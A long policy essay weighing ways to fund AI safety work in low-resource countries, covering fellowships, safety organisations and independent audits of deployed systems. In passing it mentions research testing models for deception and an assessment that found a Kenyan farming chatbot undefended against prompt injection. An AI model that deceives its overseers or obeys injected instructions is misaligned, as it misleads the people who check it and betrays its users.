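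Until someone does this, the theory is more useful for identifying what a particular country lacks than for choosing one kind of funding for every country. India already has many people who can train and debug models, so the closely related knowledge it lacks is more likely to be knowledge of safety itself, and another general degree programme would probably add little. The case for general training is stronger in a country with functioning universities and competent research managers but few machine-learning specialists. Malawi lacks most of these things, so a funder there might do best to start with something smaller than a master's programme, such as paying two lecturers to improve existing programming and statistics courses and add model evaluation to them.

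## The case for funding specific safety organisations

Suppose the two Malawian lecturers add model evaluation to their courses, and their best students graduate knowing how to test a language model. A bank or a telephone company may offer those students jobs, but nobody in Malawi is likely to offer them one in AI safety. Defenders of targeted funding start from this lack of safety jobs. They argue that trained people take up safety work when someone pays them, supervises them and gives them a question to answer, so a funder who wants safety work should pay for an organisation that can do all three.

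### Why safety might need its own organisations

Few people dispute that safety makes up a small share of AI research. Defenders of targeted funding also claim that this share does not grow by itself when the rest of the field grows. If it did, a funder could increase it by supporting machine learning research in general.

The broad programmes in Africa give this claim some support. Safety is not a stated purpose of either the new computing cluster in Cape Town or the African research councils' call for proposals. AI for Development, which pays for the cluster, took up safety in 2025, but only through a separate decision by its funders to pay for a safety hub. According to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is the newest addition to the programme's network of laboratories at public universities.

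Companies may not fill the gap either. At a meeting during India's AI summit in February 2026, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant argued that firms leave safety out of their financial planning and that "there is no penalty of not being safe" (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). If he is right, a graduate has little commercial reason to learn safety testing. But this is one executive's opinion, and a programme that doesn't list safety may still support some safety work.

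Another argument is that a dedicated organisation supplies what trained people lack. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, had a master's degree in machine learning and was partway through a doctorate when a personal grant let him try safety research on the side. He then joined MATS, a research mentoring programme, where he decided that nobody was properly testing models for deception. He founded Apollo Research to do it, and he says Apollo would not exist without MATS, which gave him time to develop an agenda and introduced him to his first colleagues. His story appears in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an early 2026 essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Hobbhahn already had the general expertise that broad funding would pay for, but he still needed the grant, the mentors and the colleagues.

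An agenda matters especially where the important failures are local. Digital Watch reported that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation told the Indian meeting that the phrase for "waters have broken" in some local languages translates literally as "thrown away water". A medical chatbot that took the phrase literally could miss an emergency. An ordinary machine-learning department might have the skills to find this failure, but only a group whose job was to test medical chatbots would have much reason to look.

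Defenders also say that an organisation can start within months. The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town closed applications on 1 October 2025, began in January and ended in April with fellows presenting their research. A master's programme could hardly have admitted its first students in that time, and a government institute would also take longer. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues) proposed six months for a feasibility study of safety institutes in the Global South and two years to begin implementation. However, an existing organisation ran the Cape Town fellowship. A new group in Malawi would first have to register, open a bank account and find staff.

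Finally, a safety organisation gives governments a point of contact on AI safety. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, said at the same meeting that many countries of the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that civil society organisations could fill the gap. Some already have access to officials. One Nigerian group, whose appeal *Learn Launch* on the crowdfunding site Manifund asks for money for refreshments and students' transport fares, says it organised the country's first AI safety summit, with the director-general of Nigeria's information technology agency as keynote speaker.

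A keynote speech does not show that the agency took any advice, and a ministry could also ask a university lecturer. Advising the ministry would be part of the safety group's job, which is an advantage, but the group may have closed by the next time the ministry needs advice.

### The Coefficient Giving survey

The Coefficient Giving essay acknowledges that its testimonials are cherry-picked, so Hobbhahn's story is only an illustration. The larger body of evidence is the foundation's 2023 survey of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so. It asked them to name the four influences that had mattered most to their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Although they could name anything, including a partner or their own curiosity, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the foundation's capacity-building team was funding.

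Of the 329 people covered by a table in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 82 named a university group, 66 named 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, and 38 named conferences run by effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Only nine named Redwood Research, which employs safety researchers, and six named MATS, which was still new in the years the survey mostly reflects. The result is therefore better evidence for student groups and careers advice than for a five-person team that tests models. It supports the claim that deliberate efforts can change careers, but provides little evidence about which kind of organisation a funder should start with.

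The author concedes several biases. The foundation found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through capacity-building organisations, so the sample probably included too many people those organisations had helped. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have made them think of programmes funded by Coefficient Giving. The answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now.

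The survey is also limited because it looked mainly at people who had already entered the field or were close to it. Suppose 50 people in a country work on safety and 30 of them credit a student group. The survey result would be 60% whether the group had 100 members or 10,000, but 30% of members would have become safety workers in the first case and only 0.3% in the second. A funder needs to know that rate, and also how many of the 30 would have entered the field without the group. A grant's counterfactual effect is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. People's own accounts of their careers are weak evidence of this effect, because nobody can observe the career they would otherwise have had.

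These problems become worse when a funder applies the result to Nairobi or Manila. The respondents included employees of AI companies and staff of leading safety organisations, and the essay does not report where they lived or grew up. But its testimonials show how much the programmes depended on nearby people and jobs. Adam Kaufman joined a student group at Harvard, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat and later went to work for Redwood. Rachel Weinberg, who founded a conference on AI, doubts that she would have felt qualified to do so if she had lived outside the San Francisco Bay Area. A student group in Nairobi could be just as persuasive, but it could not easily introduce someone to an employer at a weekend retreat.

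The effect could also be larger in Nairobi. A Kenyan student who never finds the safety group may have no other chance to hear about the subject, while a Harvard student has many. Money might also matter more. Hobbhahn said his personal grant removed worries about whether safety research was financially responsible, and a graduate who helps support a family has more reason to worry about this. The survey cannot show which of these differences is greater.

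### How much money reaches low-resource countries

The capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* does not break that total down by country, but the largest recipients it lists are all based in rich countries. They include MATS, BlueDot Impact (which runs online safety courses), the London Initiative for Safe AI and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. The projects the author would most like to see include programmes for mid-career professionals in the Bay Area.

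A few grants to low-resource countries are on record. Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 for Cecil Abungu to run a fellowship for undergraduates and recent graduates across English-speaking Africa. It also gave $117,000 to AI Safety South Africa. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina* lists another grant, for scholarships that pair students at the University of Buenos Aires with established researchers there, but does not give the amount. The two known amounts total $411,000. Even if the foundation had paid both in 2025, they would have been less than 0.3% of that year's total.

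Grants for similar purposes also differ in size. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records about $1.65 million in general support for the London centre, 14 times what AI Safety South Africa received for the same purpose. The ratio shows how much more the foundation was willing to give an established hub, but it is not evidence of unfairness, because the London centre may serve far more people and the two grants may cover different periods.

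These figures leave out some benefits to poorer countries. Online courses can reach students anywhere, and two of AI Safety South Africa's staff once taught or led discussions for BlueDot. Other funders also contribute, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the fund's 2025 round at about $34 million for 89 organisations, with 86% of the money going to AI. The analysis sorts recipients by cause rather than by country, so the share that reaches organisations in low-resource countries is unknown, but the grants on record suggest that it is very small.

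A small share could mean that funders have overlooked good organisations, or that there are few good organisations to fund. The Cape Town fellowship is some evidence for the first explanation. When it appealed for more money, it had enough for six fellows, and its organisers thought 12 to 15 would be ideal. It eventually took ten, so at least one group could use more money than it had.

### What the organisations have done

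AI Safety South Africa, which ran that fellowship, has the clearest record of technical work. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* lists its main grants as the $117,000 in core funding and a further $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, for research on evaluation methods. The total, $251,000, is roughly what a five-person group in Malawi might cost. The appeal names four staff members. They had run two introductory safety courses with more than 100 participants each, and a team of four had completed four paid assignments for the British institute. The organisation also says it helped at least ten people move into safety careers.

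The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026) reports that about one applicant in 100 won a place. The fellowship cost about $20,500 per person for three months. Stipends took 46% of this and computing power only 2%, or about $410, although Lambda, a cloud company, also provided GPU time. The fellows studied how AI systems and people can cooperate. One of them, Omer Abead, built a test of whether AI agents share private information appropriately with other agents. The director of AI Safety South Africa called the outcomes "phenomenal", but it is too early to know what the fellows will do next, and the organisers' own report cannot replace an outside assessment.

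The fellows came from two African countries (South Africa and Sudan), three rich countries (Singapore, the United States and Switzerland), and China, India and Brazil. The programme evidently built an organisation in Cape Town that can run a research fellowship, but it did less to increase the number of African safety researchers than its location suggests.

The ILINA Program, which Abungu founded, concentrates more directly on African researchers. His $294,000 grant from Open Philanthropy was for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a moral priority. ILINA now works on catastrophic risks from AI. In 2024 it offered fellows $3,500 each. In its appeal on Manifund, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, it asks for enough to pay $12,000, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere. At the time of the appeal it still needed $79,950, which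 would cover six stipends and about $8,000 for travel. ILINA says that it has helped talented Africans into leading fellowships and organisations, but the appeal gives no numbers. Its published research includes the 2024 paper on highly capable AI. For its next fellowship, ILINA invites projects that turn evaluation results and data on AI's effects in Africa into advice for African policymakers (*ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*).

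The Global Center on AI Governance is larger and deals mostly with policy. Its *GCG Annual Report* (2026) records 13 staff, more than 45 publications and over 1,000 people registered for a free online course. The center's staff also took up 16 appointments to academic posts and national and regional advisory bodies, which is better evidence of influence than a conference speech. Its main funders are the British and Canadian agencies behind AI for Development. It has also worked with Google on training for African data protection authorities, and with Meta on aligning AI governance across regions. This work may be entirely sound, but a group that planned to audit those companies' products would need to show that it was independent of them.

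The centre is also helping the University of Cape Town set up the African Hub. The hub has a multi-year grant, and the UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists an honours course in AI safety among its planned programmes. Supporters of either kind of funding could cite the hub. It exists because somebody paid specifically for safety, but it was able to draw on a university and a research network that broad funding had already strengthened.

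Eswatini's centre is newer still. According to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, the training company and consultancy AICE Africa and the Eswatini Standards Authority launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence on 27 October 2026. They intend to train standards officers, auditors and regulators and to hold a summit in July 2027. They also propose a laboratory that would test AI systems and publish a baseline report on African standards. The newspaper's report on the launch mentions no budget. The Standards Authority says it will begin by changing its own operations, which is a sensible first step but leaves the laboratory some way off.

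If the laboratory opens, regulators and businesses may have more reason to take notice of its findings than of most charities', because a standards authority is a public body. It would probably be short of staff who can run the tests, and a training course in management standards would not teach people to run them.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI tries to make up for the small size of such organisations by joining them together. Digital Futures Lab launched it in February 2026 with the Global Center on AI Governance, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio and International Innovation Corps. At the launch, members planned five projects for the first year, according to Digital Watch: building tests for models in many languages, classifying harms related to gender, writing guidelines for governments that buy AI, developing methods for evaluating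 AI's effects on jobs, and studying how well AI tools serve clinicians. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned at the launch that several such networks were starting at once and said they should coordinate instead of competing. A small group that joined all of them might spend much of its time in meetings.

### Field-building since 2022

Earlier efforts to build safety organisations in poorer countries had mixed results. Renan Araujo, a Brazilian organiser, described them in 2023. He drew on his work for Condor Camp, which looked for Brazilian university students who might work on catastrophic risks, and on conversations with dozens of people running similar projects elsewhere. He wrote that money was fairly easy to get until November 2022, and that funders tried many small projects in countries with almost no safety community. Much of the benefit came from learning what worked.

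In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to AI safety. Other funders became slower and more cautious, and many projects in poorer countries stalled or closed. Some received money months later, after their organisers had found other work. Araujo thought the interruption did more harm in these countries because organisers there more often had to help support their families. The scandal also damaged the field's reputation. Araujo heard from Brazil, India and Mexico of professors and other experts who warned newcomers that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult.

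Interest recovered after the release of ChatGPT and a widely publicised open letter on AI risk in March 2023, but Araujo did not think new groups should rush to advise governments. Officials who met an amateurish safety group might turn to one of the many other organisations seeking their attention and not come back. He advised new groups to start by teaching a few colleagues, get feedback from experienced people and approach senior officials only after building a record. This conflicts with the claim that a new organisation quickly gives a government someone to call. The organisation might be available within months, but on Araujo's advice it should spend its first year or two preparing to advise officials.

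Since then, funding has returned from a wider range of sources. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund all supported the Cape Town fellowship. British government money has reached the region through AI for Development and the AI Security Institute. An organisation with several funders is less likely to close when one withdraws, but ILINA's appeal shows that even an established programme may have to raise its stipends from individual donors.

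Condor Camp was moving from catastrophic risks in general towards AI when Araujo wrote, and ILINA has made a similar move. This narrower focus probably makes it easier for funders to judge whether a project is producing safety work, because they can look for tests, papers and people in safety jobs instead of a general interest in the long-term future.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to targeted funding in Araujo's account is that poor work could do harm. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* also acknowledges that capacity-building can misrepresent ideas, put off potential sympathisers, or give influence to the wrong people. Its author's best guess is that the benefits have far outweighed the harm, but this is a personal assessment by someone whose team made many of the grants.

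Funders can reduce the risk by starting with a small grant and asking an experienced evaluator elsewhere to check the first results before publication. An outside engineer who reran the Chichewa test, for example, would have a good chance of noticing that the software had cut off the model's replies. The British institute's assignments gave AI Safety South Africa a similar safeguard, because the team had a defined task and a client able to judge the answer.

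Araujo also knew of people from poorer countries who were convinced by the arguments for safety, went abroad to train and ended up making AI models more capable. At one conference he had at least three conversations with people who mainly wanted to build AI applications. These anecdotes do not show how often this happens. Broad funding carries the same risk, and probably more of it, because a general machine-learning graduate has had no particular encouragement to work on safety. The objection is therefore a reason to follow what trainees do afterwards, but not to prefer the master's programme.

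The worry that talented people would have entered the field anyway is harder to answer, especially for selective programmes. Applicants to the Cape Town fellowship included authors at leading machine-learning conferences and students from Oxford and Stanford, and a programme that takes one applicant in 100 will tend to choose people who already have other opportunities. Some might have found another route within a few months. A course open to 100 people in Cape Town is likely to reach more people who had no alternative, though a smaller proportion of its participants will become researchers.

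Funders could cheaply test whether programmes lead people into safety work who would not otherwise have done it. Programmes already rank their applicants, so they could follow the ten lowest-ranked people they accepted and the ten highest-ranked people they rejected for two or three years, then compare how many in each group were doing safety work. Twenty people would be too few for a firm conclusion, but several programmes could combine their results. Because the two groups would have been nearly equal at the start, funders would learn much more about the programmes' effect from this comparison than from another survey of people already in the field.

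### The case for existing hubs

A funder who accepts that safety needs dedicated organisations might still prefer to support them in London or Berkeley. The argument for this starts with what Coefficient Giving's grantmaker calls the multiplier effect. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on safety adds almost a second career to their own. The gain depends on how good the friend's work is, which depends on mentors, colleagues and employers, most of whom are in a few cities. On this view, a funder who found a gifted Malawian engineer would do better to pay for a fellowship in London than to build an organisation around them in Lilongwe.

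According to one testimonial, a workshop in Berkeley introduced Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, to leading researchers and funders while he was a doctoral student in Australia. A graduate from Malawi might gain even more from such a trip. An established centre also already has administrators, lawyers and a reputation, while a new one has to spend money acquiring them before it produces any research.

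Defenders of local organisations reply that hubs are expensive and often hard to enter. On Manifund, the Cape Town organisers claim that their city is a cheaper alternative to British and American hubs and can help researchers who face restrictive visa rules. The visa argument is strong for people who could not otherwise attend. The cost argument is plausible, but we would need a comparable figure from London or Berkeley to know how much cheaper Cape Town is at $20,500 per fellow.

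The Cape Town programme also shows that some of a hub's advantages can be made available elsewhere. Its fellows had mentors at Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto, and on-site research managers who helped them day to day. Jobs are harder to move away from hubs. AI Safety South Africa says the people it helped include an engineer who works for BlueDot and a MATS fellow. Both results are good for AI safety as a whole, but a funder of existing hubs would welcome them too, and they do not necessarily leave South Africa with more people to test the systems it uses.

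The choice therefore depends on what work the funder wants done. Existing hubs probably offer better value for general safety research, such as a new method for detecting deception in models, because good supervision is scarce and the result is equally useful wherever it is discovered. A team in Berkeley would lose most of its advantage on a test of fraud in Chichewa or an audit of a Malawian lender, because it would need local speakers, contacts and perhaps legal authority.

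A funder in Malawi could combine the two approaches. It might pay about $41,000, based on the fellowship's reported cost, to train two engineers in Cape Town. It could also promise each of them a year's salary to run the Chichewa test at home, with a mentor checking the results. If they did it well, the funder could hire three more people and turn the project into an organisation.

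## The case for paying for evaluations and requiring audits first

The two engineers in that plan would run the Chichewa test because a funder had promised them a salary. If lenders don't have to show that their scoring tools treat market traders fairly, and hospitals don't have to show that their triage tools work on their own patients, engineers who can check this will have few other customers.

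Some auditors therefore think funders should start by creating demand for audits. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue that audits are rare in poorer regions because nobody has to pay for them, and that "capacity follows funded demand". They wrote the paper for the Eticas Foundation, the charitable arm of a company that audits AI systems. They want the institutions that finance AI in these regions to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. A funder who agreed would first commission audits and persuade larger donors to require them, and leave the master's programme and the safety group until later.

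### Counting the audits

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over the past decade, or roughly ten to fifteen on their strictest definition. By comparison, a 2024 inventory by Sebastián Smart, which they cite, lists 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

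They count work by second parties, who usually have a contract with the system's owner or backer, and by third parties, who have no such tie. They leave out journalism, advocacy and surveys of countries' readiness for AI. They do not describe how they searched, so the figure is best read as a count of the work an experienced auditing firm knows about.

The total also depends heavily on what counts as an audit. They name eight audits in the strict sense, two of which were never released by the institutions that commissioned them. GobLab, a laboratory at a Chilean university, has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models and published short summaries, and Eticas has carried out thirteen light assessments in Africa and Asia. Including all of these would take the total past twenty. But even forty would be very few compared with the number of systems in use, so the main conclusion holds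 despite the loose counting.

The strict audits come from only a few countries. Five concern Latin American systems, and the other three tested commercial face and speech recognition services on Indian users. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

Two of their cases suggest that the obstacle to an audit is sometimes access rather than money or skill. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that matches people's records across databases, but could not get access to it. In Buenos Aires, examiners got access to a facial recognition system only after a lawsuit. The law allowed officials to use the system only to find fugitives, but court-ordered examinations showed that it had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court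 declared the system unconstitutional. A development bank could demand the same access without a lawsuit if it did so before paying out the loan.

### A child-welfare model

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to decide which children its welfare offices should look at first. The model scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables and suggested alerts for those in the top 5% of estimated risk. The international institution that had paid for the system prompted the audit and secured broad access to the data.

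The model's developers reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who went on to have the outcome than to a randomly chosen child who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The measure describes the whole ranking, but a welfare office acts only on the children above the alert threshold. At that threshold, the model flagged 73% of the children who went on to have the outcome.

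Galdon Clavell and Magaard say the 0.94 is inflated because the outcome is rare, at about 3 children in 1,000. This is not quite right, since the measure compares a child who has the outcome with one who does not, and so does not depend on how common the outcome is. Rarity matters more for the share of alerts that are correct. Among 100,000 children, about 300 would have the outcome. If the model flagged 5,000 children and caught 73% of the 300, it would find 219 and miss 81. The other 4,781 alerts would be false, so only about 4% of all alerts would be correct. Flagging 5,000 children at random would find about 15 of the 300, so the model is far better than chance, but a caseworker would still have no good reason to dismiss concerns about a child because the model had not flagged them.

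The audit also found that the model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separated them from their family, rather than whether the child would be harmed. The developers chose this outcome from five they considered because the model could predict it best. A child whose abuse never came to the agency's attention therefore counted as a child without the problem. The developers also excluded 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information from the training data, yet the model scored them every month.

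Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. The 2026 summary does not name the country, for confidentiality. Outsiders therefore cannot check these figures or find out whether the ministry changed anything.

### A hospital alarm in Brazil

The Inter-American Development Bank published the second audit in full, so outsiders can check it. Robô Laura monitors hospital patients' vital signs and alerts staff to those who may be getting worse. Eticas compared the system's predictions of death with what happened, using 2,874 patient records from 2020 at one hospital in southern Brazil. Laura predicted far more deaths than occurred, apparently so that it would miss fewer patients. It predicted that 31.2% of the men would die, and 17.4% did. It predicted that 26.2% of the women would die, and 12.3% did.

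The most striking result was for patients aged 18 to 39. The share of alerts that were correct (the positive predictive value) was 67.9% for men and 39.3% for women. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021) concludes that the system tends to underestimate the risk to young women, and advises telling hospital staff about this.

The report's tables give that conclusion little support. Each percentage rests on 28 alerts, of which 19 were correct for men and 11 for women. A low positive predictive value also means more false alarms, not underestimated risk. The false-negative rate, the share of deaths that occurred without an alert, is a better measure of underestimation. It was 5.0% for young men and 8.3% for young women, but Laura missed only one patient in each group.

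Most of the gap in correct alerts probably arises because fewer young women died (5.5%, compared with 14.0% of young men). When deaths are rarer, a larger share of alerts will be false even if the system works equally well for both sexes. Among the young patients who survived, Laura raised false alarms at similar rates for men (9 of 123, or 7.3%) and women (17 of 205, or 8.3%).

The audit was still useful. For example, it found that Laura identified patients by bed number, which made it easier to work out who they were, and it recommended stronger security. But the finding that Galdon Clavell and Magaard single out five years later is weaker than it looks, and a hospital that acted on it might worry about the wrong problem. Buying an audit does not guarantee a sound conclusion, so the tables have to be public and someone else has to be able to read them.

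It is also unclear how independent the audit was. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call it a second-party audit in their text and a third-party audit in a table, while the original report uses neither term. "Second-party" is the better label, because Eticas agreed the scope with the Inter-American Development Bank, shared its plan with Laura's team and received the data from them. The bank also describes Laura as an ally of its regional AI initiative that took part voluntarily. *Laura Digital Emergency Department (Laura Digital ED) with Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an entry in the Early Warning System's database of development projects, lists a project at the same bank for a digital emergency department from Laura, so the bank may have had an interest in the product's success as well as in its faults.

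### Thirteen lighter assessments

Funders can also pay for assessments that are shorter than full audits. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas worked with FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development agency GIZ, on thirteen of these in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The systems included a cashew disease detector in Ghana, a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a chatbot that advises farmers in Kenya and India. Their developers shared documents, code and data, and took part in long interviews.

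Many of the recommendations were simple because the systems were still young. Eticas advised the team behind a Ugandan tool for estimating coffee yields to balance the numbers of men and women in its training data and anonymise farmers' records before releasing them. The developers of the farming chatbot had tested its answers carefully, but had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads.

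Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe all thirteen of their engagements as small and cheap but give no prices, so a funder cannot tell how many assessments would cost as much as one fellowship. They also attribute the low cost partly to their experience of several hundred audits and assessments elsewhere. A new group in Malawi would not have that experience, although the method and worked examples that Eticas and GIZ have published should help it learn faster.

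According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, a team that followed every recommendation gained no certificate, no advantage in bidding for government contracts and no better access to funding. Even well-meaning developers therefore had little reason to pay for a second assessment themselves. A funding condition is meant to solve this problem.

### Conditions on grants and loans

Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose five clauses that a funder could write into a grant, loan or procurement contract. The first requires independent evaluation from design through to use, in proportion to the system's power over people and paid for from the project's budget. The second focuses the evaluation on effects on people, which local communities and experts would help to establish. Under the third, funders would add AI risk to their existing checks on grantees and studies of whether programmes work. Under the fourth,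 everyone would commit to publishing the findings before anyone knows what they are, so that they are not suppressed. The fifth directs spending towards open tools that do not depend on one vendor. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that people in the regions concerned should have the capacity to evaluate.

Their own record most clearly supports the publication clause. If the child-welfare audit's contract had included one, outsiders could have checked the audit report as easily as Laura's.

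Large funders apparently require much less. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year, concentrated in about a dozen institutions. They know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, which sets rules for limiting harm from its projects, does not mention AI. Major philanthropic programmes ask applicants to show that they are aware of responsible-AI issues. Newer initiatives follow the same pattern, including Current AI, which opened with $400 million, and Humanity AI, to which ten foundations have pledged $500 million over five years.

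It is hard to prove that a requirement does not exist, and individual loan agreements may contain clauses that outsiders never see. But the child-welfare audit shows that a funder can insist on an inspection, so a lack of legal power cannot always be the obstacle.

Such conditions would cover a welfare system that the Malawian government built with a development loan, but not a lender in Blantyre funded by private investors or a frontier model that Malawians use on their phones. The proposal therefore addresses some of the deployment risks on Orembo's list much better than the dangers that concern Abungu and colleagues. A funder worried about frontier models would have to create demand by paying for evaluations directly, as the UK AI Security Institute did with AI Safety South Africa.

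### Does capacity follow demand?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard support their central claim mainly with historical comparisons. They say that American securities law in the 1930s created the modern financial-audit industry almost from nothing. They also point to the Equator Principles, under which banks have required borrowers since 2003 to assess the environmental and social effects of large projects. In their account, these principles and similar World Bank rules built a profession of assessors in developing countries.

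The first comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the United States already had an established accounting profession when Congress passed the securities laws. The second is closer to AI audits in Malawi, but it leaves out how many assessors the rules produced, how long this took, and how many of the senior assessors were local.

Their best figures come from medicine. In 2005, medical journals began to refuse clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. Among large publicly funded trials in cardiovascular medicine, the share that reported a positive result fell from 57% before registration became compulsory to 8% afterwards. Other changes in research may have contributed to that fall, but it suggests that a gatekeeper's condition can greatly change what people disclose. The example offers little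 evidence about capacity, because the researchers already knew how to run trials.

The distribution of existing audits also fits the claim imperfectly. To audit a system that predicted teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed its published method. GobLab is also part of a university. Neither group appears to have needed a funding condition, but both could draw on existing academic expertise, which is consistent with the absorptive-capacity argument. South Africa has strong universities too, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no published audit there, so expertise alone does not seem to be enough either.

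Eticas sells audits, so it has a commercial interest in whether they are required. Galdon Clavell is also president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, whose members would presumably gain work from an audit requirement. The paper discloses both facts. The argument may still be right, but much of the evidence that audits are feasible and cheap comes from Eticas's own projects, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

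The paper says that the audit gap is not at root a capacity problem, but one of its headings calls state capacity "the binding constraint". The two statements are compatible if the first is about auditors and the second is about the ministries that receive their reports. There may be enough auditors, or there soon could be, while the ministries lack the staff or the authority to act. An audit report is worth little if nobody can act on it, just as Galdon Clavell and Magaard say a landslide warning is worth little if nobody can carry it from a dashboard to a village.

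New York City shows that a legal requirement can have little effect even where experts are plentiful. Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit, which compares the rates at which a tool selects or favours people from different groups. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, citing Wright and colleagues (2024), report that fewer than 5% of covered employers published an audit, and that the published audits showed acceptable results.

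Some employers may have ignored the law, while others may have decided that it did not apply to them. Those that expected bad results also had the most reason to keep quiet. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that a tool can pass this kind of overall comparison and still treat one group unfairly at a particular stage of hiring. New York had enough people who could calculate the ratio between two selection rates. But a requirement also has to specify who must comply, what the auditor must measure and what happens to those who do nothing.

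### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to design an audit requirement comes from a field experiment on factories in western India. In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat required yearly environmental audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the plant and the state regulator.

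The system's rules were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. The requirement supported a market of 42 audit firms in 2009. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing measurements.

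*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules, and the rest kept the existing system.

| | Existing system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
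| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund raised for the study, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the readings matched the repeat tests |

The repeat tests, which the researchers call back-checks, usually took place within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit and covered the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the colleges test a sample of plants still under the existing system, so they could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

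In 29% of audits under the existing system, auditors reported a reading as within the legal limit when the back-check showed it was above. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, a reduction of about 80%. They also reported pollution levels that were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary).

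Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found more truthful reporting under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants stood to lose the most from an honest report.

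The experiment tested all the changes together, so the contribution of each is unknown. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The new rules did not increase participation. About 70% of plants in each group submitted an audit, although some of the rest were exempt or had closed.

Applying these results to AI is an analogy, but it reveals a gap in the proposal from Galdon Clavell and Magaard. They want evaluation to be funded from the project's own budget but do not say who should choose the auditor. If a ministry or company that receives a grant picks and pays its own auditor, it will recreate the system that failed in Gujarat. A funder could avoid this by holding back the audit money, assigning the auditor itself and paying a fixed fee that covers the work.

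Back-checks would be harder to arrange for AI audits than for pollution audits, which measure agreed substances with standard instruments. AI auditors have to decide which groups, errors and outcomes to examine. A second team that reran the Laura analysis would get the same 67.9% and 39.3%, so a useful back-check would also have to assess how the first team interpreted those figures.

### Demand without auditors

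The Gujarat experiment improved the work of existing auditors. More of them volunteered than the researchers needed, and engineering colleges were available to check their readings. The experiment cannot show what happens when a funder requires an audit in a country where hardly anyone can do one, and there is no direct evidence of this for AI.

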